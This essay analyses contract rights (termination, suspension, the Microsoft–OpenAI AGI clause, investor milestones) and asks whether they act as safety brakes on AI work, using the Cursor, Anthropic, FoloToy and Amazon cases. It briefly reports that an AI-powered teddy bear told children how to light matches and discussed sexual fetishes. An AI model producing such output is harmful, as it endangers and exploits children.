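# Contract rights to stop, suspend or withdraw from AI work, and whether they act as safety brakes

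## How a contract can stop AI work

Companies build, run and sell artificial intelligence under contracts, many of which give one side a stop right, meaning a right to suspend, end or withdraw from the work, or to stop supplying something the work needs. OpenAI used one on August 28, 2026, after the rocket company SpaceX bought Cursor, a tool for writing code with the help of AI models, including some of OpenAI's. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its contract with Cursor, proposed to shut off access on November 12, and ruled out supplying future models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns the company.

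OpenAI gave mixed reasons for its decision. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because companies run by Elon Musk had broken contracts before. It also pointed to a "new level of accountability" for its coming model, Astra, as AI grows more capable. SpaceX also owns xAI, which builds rival models. A stop right is a safety brake only if, in practice, it halts or limits AI work because the work is dangerous. It is hard to tell how much danger influenced OpenAI's decision, and the same difficulty arises with most stop rights.

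### Who contracts with whom

AI work depends on compute, the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient example of the chain of contracts upstream and downstream of an AI laboratory because some of its contracts became public in October 2026.

The owners of hardware and buildings are at the bottom. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company, backed by those four financial firms, that will buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, a chip designer, and lease them to Anthropic. Buildings are leased separately. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data center company TeraWulf. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and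 Microsoft run their own data centers and rent out the computing power. Anthropic has promised them and a few smaller providers at least $475 billion in future purchases, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

The laboratory then sells access to its models. Some buyers use the models themselves. Others, as Cursor did, build them into products for their own users, while resellers mainly pass the access on. These contracts are much looser than the ones for compute. Kahn reports, citing Anthropic's filing, that many of the company's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

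The remaining group is investors, some of whom are also suppliers. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic computing power and fund it. Broadcom has committed up to $42 billion in notes, a form of loan, to cover the quarterly fees Anthropic owes it for leased equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. When a company is both supplier and creditor, using its rights in one role affects what it stands to collect in the other.

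### The main kinds of stop right

Termination for convenience means ending a contract without giving a reason, usually after a notice period. Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company whose service lets customers train and run models. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow either party to leave "at any time for any reason" on written notice. SpaceX and Anthropic have a similar right in their agreement on computing power, with ninety days' notice. A party can use such a right because of danger, price or rivalry, and doesn't have to tell anyone which.

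A party can terminate for breach only if the other side has broken the contract, and it must usually give that side some time to fix the breach. A dangerous use of AI can be grounds for termination if it is forbidden by an acceptable use policy, a supplier's list of forbidden uses that forms part of the contract. A customer who uses a model in a forbidden way breaches the contract, whether or not the use is legal.

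Suspension is a temporary halt while the contract stays in force. It is the quickest of these tools, but the customer may have to keep paying. A customer suspended by Thinking Machines Lab, for example, still owes all fees and charges it incurs during the suspension.

A license or contract may also end, or become cancellable, when a specified event occurs. Under the former AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, a declaration of artificial general intelligence would have changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Changes of ownership are much more common. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), many compute contracts treat the sale of the customer as a transfer of the contract, which requires the provider's consent. If the customer is sold without that consent, the provider may be able to terminate the contract,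 raise the price, take back reserved capacity or demand immediate payment of all remaining committed spending.

Finally, an investor can promise money in stages and attach a condition to each stage. If the company misses a condition, the investor can keep the money without having to terminate anything. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Such conditions probably discourage caution. A laboratory that held back a model because it was dangerous would sell less and might also lose the next payment.

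Some contracts leave out the right to stop, or make it too expensive to use. A non-cancelable commitment, which lawyers also call "take-or-pay", is a promise to pay for capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. Mayer Brown lists it among the common features of compute contracts.

### One clause, part by part

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for businesses that use its models, contain four stop rights. Each has a trigger, the event that must occur before anyone can use the right, and a decider, the person or body that decides whether the event has occurred.

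| Right | Trigger | Decider | Notice | Chance to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | None | Either party | 30 days from Anthropic; the customer may leave on giving notice | None |
| Termination for breach | A material breach by the other side | The party giving notice, subject to arbitration | 30 days, with details of the breach | Yes, within the 30 days |
| Termination for illegality | The law forbids Anthropic to serve the customer | Anthropic, on reasonable belief | Immediate | None |
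| Suspension | Attack, misuse, illegality, higher costs, or a stop by Anthropic's own vendor | Anthropic, on reasonable belief; for a vendor's stop, the vendor | Reasonable efforts to notify in writing | Access returns after the cause is cured, where that is possible |

The suspension clause is the one Anthropic would use if it had to act quickly, and it covers both safety and commercial concerns. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that there is a risk to the services, which means a risk to Anthropic's own systems. Harm to the public, such as a planned attack, is not a separate trigger. It is covered only through the usage policy, Anthropic's name for its acceptable use policy, because violating that policy is also a ground for suspension. Anthropic may also suspend a customer for building a competing product or because of a "material increase in the cost of providing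 the Services".

The trigger involving vendors lets Anthropic cut off customers who depended on a cloud provider if that provider cuts off Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't have to form any belief about those customers first, and it owes them nothing for the consequences.

Anthropic decides whether the other triggers are met, and the only limit is that its belief must be reasonable. An arbitrator could later find the belief unreasonable, but the customer would have been without service in the meantime. Thinking Machines Lab has more freedom to decide, because its use policy bans anything harmful or objectionable "in our sole discretion", which leaves an arbitrator much less to review.

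Anthropic can suspend a customer's access without advance warning, but it has to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the problem is cured. The terms set no maximum length for a suspension, so if the problem is never cured, the suspension could last indefinitely and have much the same effect as termination.

After termination, the customer loses access but still owes any fees it has incurred. Confidentiality duties, dispute rules and liability limits continue to apply. These standard terms do not require a departing customer to meet a minimum spend, though a large customer's negotiated contract may well do so.

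### When the parties disagree

If a supplier stops the service and the customer thinks it had no right to, the customer can ask for damages (money for the loss) or an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it).

Under contracts like Anthropic's, a supplier that stops service wrongly but in good faith risks paying fairly little in damages. The parties must try to settle informally for 45 days before the dispute goes to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers. The arbitrator cannot award lost profits or the cost of finding a substitute, which are the two largest losses a customer is likely to suffer. With one exception for third-party claims, neither side can owe more than the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic also disclaims all liability for the consequences of a suspension.

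An injunction could do more, because a court can grant it early to keep things as they are until the case is decided. Anthropic's terms leave both sides free to seek one. American courts generally require proof that money could not repair the harm. A small firm that can switch to another model would struggle to prove that. A laboratory about to lose its data center would have a better argument, since Mayer Brown warns that a company may be unable to replace lost capacity on comparable terms within a commercially reasonable time.

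How well a right to stop works depends largely on who controls access to the technology. A cloud provider, or a laboratory that runs its model on its own computers, can cut off access first and leave the other side to sue. A company that has already handed over a copy of its technology has to go to court if the other side keeps using it.

In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. There is an exception for people whom the parties meant to benefit, but drafters often exclude it. Thinking Machines Lab's terms, for instance, rule out any "intended third-party beneficiaries". A stop right also permits a supplier to act without requiring it to, so a supplier that sees a dangerous use and does nothing has usually broken no promise to anybody. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what its customers do. Someone harmed by an AI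 product may be able to sue for negligence or over a defective product. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer who breaks the usage policy must defend Anthropic against such claims and pay for them. But this only determines who pays for a harm after it has happened, and gives the injured person no way to make Anthropic suspend the customer.

Outsiders can still use publicity to press for a suspension. In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organization, reported that a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy had explained how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes. OpenAI, whose model ran the toy, suspended the toymaker after the report, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. In a statement to Fox Business for *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous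 activities*, OpenAI cited its ban on uses that endanger or sexualize minors. The researchers had no right to demand the suspension, but their report made it embarrassing for OpenAI not to act.

### Why these rights are hard to see

The contracts that govern most of the money are not online, unlike the standard terms for small customers. Large customers and suppliers negotiate their own contracts and commonly agree to keep the terms confidential. Thinking Machines Lab posts its standard agreement online but still treats the terms as its confidential information, and it sends disputes to confidential arbitration. A dispute over a right to stop can therefore be resolved without a public judgment.

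Securities law makes some of these contracts public. Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must file their material agreements as exhibits, according to the law firm Skadden's *Guide to Maintaining Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information* (2020). Since April 2019, they have been able to redact passages without first asking the SEC's permission, provided the information is not material to investors and the company customarily treats it as private or confidential. SEC staff can request the full text and question the redactions, Skadden (2024) notes, but their review concerns what investors need to know. A term could matter a great deal to public safety and still not be material in this sense.

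Outsiders may also have to wait to see these contracts. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. Its 33 exhibits include a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google; Rijo, who reviewed them, lists no cloud services agreement. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's. Readers can therefore learn that the conditions exist but not the numbers that would trigger them. Sometimes the other party discloses a contract first, as SpaceX did with its Anthropic agreement in its own prospectus, months before Anthropic's filing was public.

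Outsiders may learn about a stop right from the contract itself, from a company's description of it, or from a journalist's sources, and these are not equally trustworthy. In the Cursor case, the information comes from a company's description, since OpenAI has described its right to cancel but has not published the clause.

### Five questions for every case

1. Is the trigger tied to danger? In the Cursor contract the trigger was a sale. A sale can make a product more dangerous, if the new owner is careless, but OpenAI would have had the same right against the most careful buyer in the world. Termination for convenience has no trigger at all, so the holder's motives are the only evidence, and the holder is usually the only one who reports them.

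2. Can the holder see the danger? A laboratory can inspect what customers send to its models, if it chooses to look. A landlord or a chip lessor sees rent and electricity. Cloud providers are somewhere in between, and how much they see depends partly on the contract: Mayer Brown advises buyers of AI companies to check what access the provider has to usage data.

3. Does the holder gain or lose by acting? A supplier who cuts off a customer loses that customer's fees. Broadcom would have more to lose, since by stopping Anthropic's work it would damage a company that owes it money; Anthropic's filing itself warns that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, as Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reported. A competitor's incentives run the other way. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes SpaceX's xAI division as Anthropic's direct rival.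 Such a holder might be quite willing to stop the work, danger or no danger.

4. Does the stop bite, or can the other side go elsewhere? Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's own AI division, by the time OpenAI gave notice, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. FoloToy's bear went on talking through Coze, a platform belonging to the Chinese company ByteDance, AFP reported. Compute is harder to replace than a model. A stop should therefore bite hardest near the bottom of the chain, where the holder also tends to see least of what the AI is doing.

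5. Does the right survive pressure and renegotiation? The parties to a contract can change it whenever they both agree, and a right to stop is worth money to the side that fears it. Mayer Brown notes that a provider free to refuse consent may ask for concessions as the price of giving it. In standard terms the supplier hardly needs to bargain: Anthropic can rewrite its own on 30 days' notice. Delay can matter as well. Anthropic's terms preserve a right that the holder is slow to use, whereas OpenAI had to cancel Cursor's contract within a fixed period or lose the chance.

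## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI could end some of the contract rights of Microsoft, its main commercial partner, by deciding that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that does most paid work better than people do, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover it. The two companies changed the AGI clause at least twice before dropping it, and OpenAI never used it.

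The original contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, in which OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The later versions are known mainly from the companies' announcements and press reports.

### The 2019 license

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said at the time that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and building a product to raise the money would change its focus. It planned instead to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, a cofounder who is now OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

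If Brockman described the deal correctly, OpenAI could at first withhold any model from Microsoft, for any reason, without deciding whether it was AGI. That freedom seems to have shrunk as Microsoft invested more. Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to the GPT-3 model in 2020, according to GeekWire's account of the trial. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 and could lose this access only if OpenAI's board decided that its AI could outsmart humans. By then the AGI clause was probably OpenAI's only contractual way to keep a new model from Microsoft.

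The 36-page contract from 2019 defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording is almost the same as in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. OpenAI's website later named the decider: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." This was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI added that "such a system is excluded from IP licenses" and from its other commercial terms with Microsoft, as CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes. (IP is intellectual property, here the models and the methods for making them.)

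Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if the board had declared AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had but risked losing access to anything developed later. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that the existing licenses would also have ended. OpenAI's wording fits the first account better, since it excludes "such a system" from the licenses but leaves the licenses in place.

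The difference matters for enforcement because OpenAI could have withheld a new model on its own but would have needed a court to stop Microsoft from using a copy it already had. In October 2020, Altman told Musk in a text message that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

TechRepublic also reports that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop its own AGI. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

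### A definition based on profit

In December 2024 The Information reported a very different definition, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Those profits came to about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage.

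The figure makes sense only because OpenAI capped what its investors could earn. Evidence from the Musk trial shows how Microsoft's cap worked. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. According to California Insider, this cap was to rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI reached it. Four such increases would raise it to about $191 billion before inflation. It isn't clear from the published reports whether the definition of AGI followed the cap. If it did, the threshold for AGI also rose each year that OpenAI hadn't paid Microsoft in full.

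It is also unclear whether the board kept its power to decide. The Information wrote that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could earn that much, which would mean the board could not declare AGI any sooner. TechRepublic describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration, so either would have been enough. The Information's account is probably the better guide because it is closer to the documents, but it is a journalist's summary of an investor document that itself summarized the contract.

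On The Information's reading, the profit test greatly weakened the clause as a safeguard. OpenAI's board could not have withheld from Microsoft a system that was very good at designing weapons but had little commercial value, because the system could not have earned the required profits. A harmless office assistant that sold extremely well would have met the test. The clause would have worked much like a repayment term, ending Microsoft's access to new technology at about the time OpenAI could first pay its early investors in full.

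The word "ability" also made the test hard to apply. A system might be able to generate $100 billion before it had generated any of it, so someone would have had to forecast how much it would generate, and the two companies would have had opposite interests in the result.

### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's approval and stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish the change by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article in The Verge. On October 28 the companies announced a new agreement. Microsoft supported the restructuring, which left it with a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion.

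OpenAI (2025) described the new terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. Different rights depended on different events:

| Term | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models made after AGI | The end of 2032, with or without AGI |
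| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | The panel's verification or the end of 2030, whichever came first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue | The panel's verification |
| The exclusivity of Microsoft's IP rights, and of its cloud service Azure as host for OpenAI's API (the interface through which developers use the models) | "AGI", without saying whether a declaration was enough |
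| Compute thresholds for models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's IP in pursuit of AGI | A declaration of AGI |

Microsoft would therefore have kept the models themselves, which had been the main thing at stake under the earlier versions. The research rights it would have lost covered the methods OpenAI used to develop its systems, as well as models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use. They did not cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), model architecture, or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to all of these.

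The compute thresholds were the only announced term that directly concerned how much AI a company could build. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to the thresholds. OpenAI published no numbers, saying only that the thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. If the thresholds worked as a ceiling, a declaration of AGI would have removed it, leaving Microsoft freer to train large models after the declaration than before.

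OpenAI said Microsoft's new rights included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not explain what these guardrails were, who would judge whether they were appropriate, or whether Microsoft would lose access to a model that lacked them. A detailed guardrail clause in the contract might have done more for safety than the whole arrangement around AGI, but that one phrase is not enough to tell.

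The announcement also gave few details about the panel. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use. Siegler, a technology writer, thought the new procedure was at least better structured than the old one, but asked who was on the panel and how its members could define AGI when nobody else had managed to.

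As OpenAI described the process, the panel's work began only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Even a well-chosen panel could therefore check only whether a declaration came too early, which would have protected Microsoft from losing its revenue share on a pretext. The panel would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI built a dangerous and very capable system and chose not to call it AGI.

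### From "unchanged" to gone

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* to reassure readers that the October terms still held. The companies did not publish the contractual definition of AGI, but they wrote that the definition and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved AGI were unchanged. A declaration of AGI would therefore still have had the effects in the table above.

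The clause lasted another two months. On April 27 the companies announced another amendment in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license became non-exclusive immediately, without any finding about AGI. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

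The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read it the same way. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, in The Verge, reported that the companies had officially dropped the clause. Brockman confirmed in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. The April announcement also does not mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether those rights still end in 2030.

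After April 27, a declaration of AGI would have changed nothing between the two companies, as far as the published terms show. A panel could no longer end Microsoft's revenue share early, and OpenAI could sell freely through Microsoft's competitors without first reaching AGI. The companies said their reasons were flexibility, certainty and spreading the benefits of AI. They did not argue that the clause was no longer needed for safety, or that something else would take over its role.

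### What a declaration could not stop

As far as the companies or reporters have described it, no version of the clause required anyone to stop training or deploying AI. A declaration of AGI would have taken rights away from Microsoft. OpenAI could have declared AGI and sold the system to the public the same day, without having to test it, limit its use or inform a regulator. Under the early versions, it might also have licensed the system to one of Microsoft's competitors.

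OpenAI's founders had considered something much closer to a safety brake. In October 2015 Altman proposed a "Safety Board" to Musk and called it the "second key" for releasing anything potentially dangerous. A month later he wrote that the planned laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent before it released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The Verge describes both emails in its list of trial exhibits. The rule would have restricted the laboratory's own releases on grounds of danger, whereas the AGI clause restricted only what one outside company could do, on grounds of capability and later perhaps profit.

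The ban on using OpenAI's research to build AGI came closest to limiting AI work itself. It probably slowed Microsoft down, or at least kept it dependent on OpenAI. But the ban covered only Microsoft, and the 2025 agreement replaced it with the compute thresholds.

### The case for the clause

The best argument for the clause is that excluding AGI from Microsoft's license would have restored OpenAI's sole control over its most important systems. When OpenAI licenses a model to Microsoft, both companies can deploy it, and a decision by OpenAI to hold the model back may not bind Microsoft. The exclusion could have prevented Microsoft from undoing a careful decision by OpenAI, although it could not make OpenAI careful.

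The board with the power to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI was also unusual. In August 2018 Altman sent Musk a term sheet for investors in the planned commercial arm. It gave OpenAI's mission precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit", and the nonprofit's directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit. It also advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed weakening the nonprofit, also described a legally enforceable duty to favor the public over investors. A board with that duty could, in principle, have kept AGI from Microsoft even at enormous cost to OpenAI's shareholders.

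The board would not have needed to prove that the system was dangerous, either. This is an advantage because a laboratory may not know how dangerous a very capable system is until it has used the system for some time. Microsoft had agreed to the exclusion in advance, so the board could have acted first and left Microsoft to challenge the decision. In a comic scenario from 2023 that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying OpenAI's investors their capped return and cutting ties with them, leaving them with "no legal recourse".

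People close to OpenAI took the idea seriously. In October 2022 Altman defended the capped-profit structure to Musk by saying OpenAI still needed a way to "give the AGI to humanity". In May 2023 Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". A working AGI exclusion would have directly addressed that worry.

Changes to the clause were therefore a loss for safety, even though the clause never forced anyone to stop. Since October 2025 Microsoft has had rights to models made after AGI, and at least for a time it also had research rights to some models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. The published terms do not make clear whether Microsoft may release a model that OpenAI has decided to withhold. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board could have prevented such a release if it believed the model was AGI.

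### The case against it

The trigger was too vague to rely on. The clause depended on a yes-or-no answer, but "highly autonomous", "most" and "economically valuable" are all open to dispute. Musk, an outsider to the contract, tried to get an answer through a 2024 lawsuit alleging that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was already AGI (Freethink, *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*). By the 2026 trial, his claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. The jury rejected his case that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The clause remained a matter between OpenAI and Microsoft, and no outsider obtained a ruling that OpenAI had met its trigger.

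A sharper definition of AGI would have helped the companies more than the public, because a system can be dangerous without being AGI. For example, a narrow system might be able to break into power grids but not do most human jobs. If OpenAI's board had wanted to keep such a system from Microsoft on safety grounds, it would have had to falsely call the system AGI.

OpenAI also had strong reasons both to declare AGI and not to, none of them related to whether the system was safe. Declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, which under the 2025 terms included a revenue share that Transformer puts at roughly 20 percent. Siegler called the board's earlier power to make the declaration a huge conflict of interest. Yet OpenAI also depended on Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in it and for several years was its exclusive cloud provider. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied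 AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* judged that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than the other way round. If the board had declared AGI in those years and shut Microsoft out, the new system would still have been running in Microsoft's data centers.

The nonprofit's independence was also less secure than the term sheet suggested. After the board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and he returned within days, OpenAI needed new directors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had put forward mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety", California Insider reported. Bret Taylor, the current chairman, testified that the outgoing board technically made the appointments, but Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, had still suggested candidates for the board that would make it.

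Finally, OpenAI could trade the clause away. In October 2025, facing a deadline, it needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring and got it by giving Microsoft rights to models made after AGI, along with other concessions. The companies have not disclosed what the clause was worth in those talks, and OpenAI also committed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services, so it is impossible to say what OpenAI got for the clause alone. In April 2026, the companies exchanged what was left of the clause for commercial certainty. The public was supposed to benefit from the clause, but nobody outside the two companies had a vote on either change.

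I think these objections defeat the case for the clause as a safety brake, but not the case for limiting what a licensee may do with a dangerous model. The clause could have helped a board that was already determined to hold AGI back, but it gave a reluctant board no reason to act, and a board that needed money could sell the rights the clause gave it.

### What Brockman's statement would have set in motion

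On September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the companies removed the clause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed his remarks to reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

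Under the 2019 definition, Brockman's statement alone would not have affected Microsoft's license, because the board decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI and he was giving a personal opinion. But the board would have found it hard to ignore a public statement like this from the company's president, and would have had to ask whether Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra laid out a circuit board, built a 3D game and drafted a tax return. These results are impressive but cover a small part of the economy. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Australian specialists disputed the claim.

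If the board had nevertheless said yes, Microsoft would have had no license to Astra or, presumably, to its successors. It would probably have kept its license to the earlier models. OpenAI could still have released Astra to its own customers as it did, first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying subscribers and developers.

Under the profit-based definition, OpenAI would have had to show that its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, or more if the threshold rose with Microsoft's cap. Brockman's view of Astra's intelligence would have mattered little. Microsoft could have pointed out that OpenAI was still trying to become profitable, and OpenAI could have replied that the test concerned what its systems could earn in future. If OpenAI had won, Microsoft would have lost access to later technology, but OpenAI would again have had no duty to hold that technology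 back.

Under the October 2025 agreement, Brockman's opinion would have had no effect until OpenAI declared AGI as a company. On the announcement's wording, that declaration would have lifted the compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work, even before the panel met. The panel would then have had to choose or apply a definition and rule on Astra. Specialists disagreed so much that it could easily have refused to verify the claim, and Microsoft would then have kept its research rights and its revenue share.

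A verdict in OpenAI's favor would have ended both, and Microsoft's exclusivity too, unless the declaration had already ended it. Microsoft would have kept Astra, because its rights to models ran through 2032 and expressly included models made after AGI, subject to the unexplained guardrails. So recognizing the most powerful system OpenAI had released as AGI would mainly have changed who paid whom and allowed more companies to sell it.

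Brockman might well have kept quiet under any of these versions. With a license or a revenue share at stake, lawyers on both sides would have examined every public remark about AGI, and a casual one could have started a dispute. By September he could make the claim without that risk. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use with no downside. Brockman's statement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's board would have decided if the clause had still been in force.

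OpenAI restricted Astra because of danger, without having to decide whether the model was AGI. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its preparedness framework, the company's own policy for severe risks. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest cyber capabilities.

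## Conditions attached by investors, acquirers and state officials

Investors, buyers and regulators have the most influence over an AI laboratory just before they agree to something it wants. Amazon attached conditions to most of a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. DeepMind's founders attached conditions to its sale to Google in 2014, and two state attorneys general attached a long list to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic designed its shares so that investors would have little say. Only the attorneys general clearly secured a power to halt AI work because of danger, and directors of OpenAI's own nonprofit hold that power.

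### Amazon's last $35 billion

Amazon promised OpenAI $15 billion at the end of March 2026 and another $35 billion later. Two days before the companies signed, while they were still negotiating, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report by The Information that OpenAI would get the $35 billion only if it reached an AGI milestone or pursued a share listing.

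The signed version is vaguer. According to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon had to pay when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon also filed the contract, *Equity Commitment* (2026), but blacked out the definition of the milestones. Reaching AGI may well be one of them, but no published text confirms it.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But his remark was about deals that AGI would end, so it doesn't rule out a clause that releases money when AGI is reached.

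OpenAI had to tell Amazon within two business days that it had met the milestone, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. Amazon could refuse if OpenAI was bankrupt, had agreed to sell itself or lacked certain regulatory approvals. Another condition concerned a "Specified Event", which Amazon also blacked out. The surrounding clauses suggest that the event could begin and end, and that Amazon did not have to pay while it lasted. The event could be a safety incident or, just as easily, a lawsuit.

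None of the visible terms let Amazon order OpenAI to stop training or hold back a model, or reclaim money because a model proved dangerous. Amazon could at most withhold the next payment, and even that would have been difficult once OpenAI had met the milestone and the other conditions. Each company could ask a court to make the other meet its obligations, and both gave up the right to argue that such an order was inappropriate.

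If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI would have received $35 billion within about a week and a half of reaching it, and nothing in the published text made the money depend on whether the system was safe. Slowing down to study a dangerous system before reaching the milestone would have delayed the payment, and because the commitment expired on December 31, 2028, a long enough pause could have lost OpenAI the money altogether. The investor would have paid OpenAI for reaching AGI, whereas under the old Microsoft license a declaration of AGI would have taken something away from an investor. However, OpenAI could also collect the $35 billion by listing its shares, which weakened the incentive.

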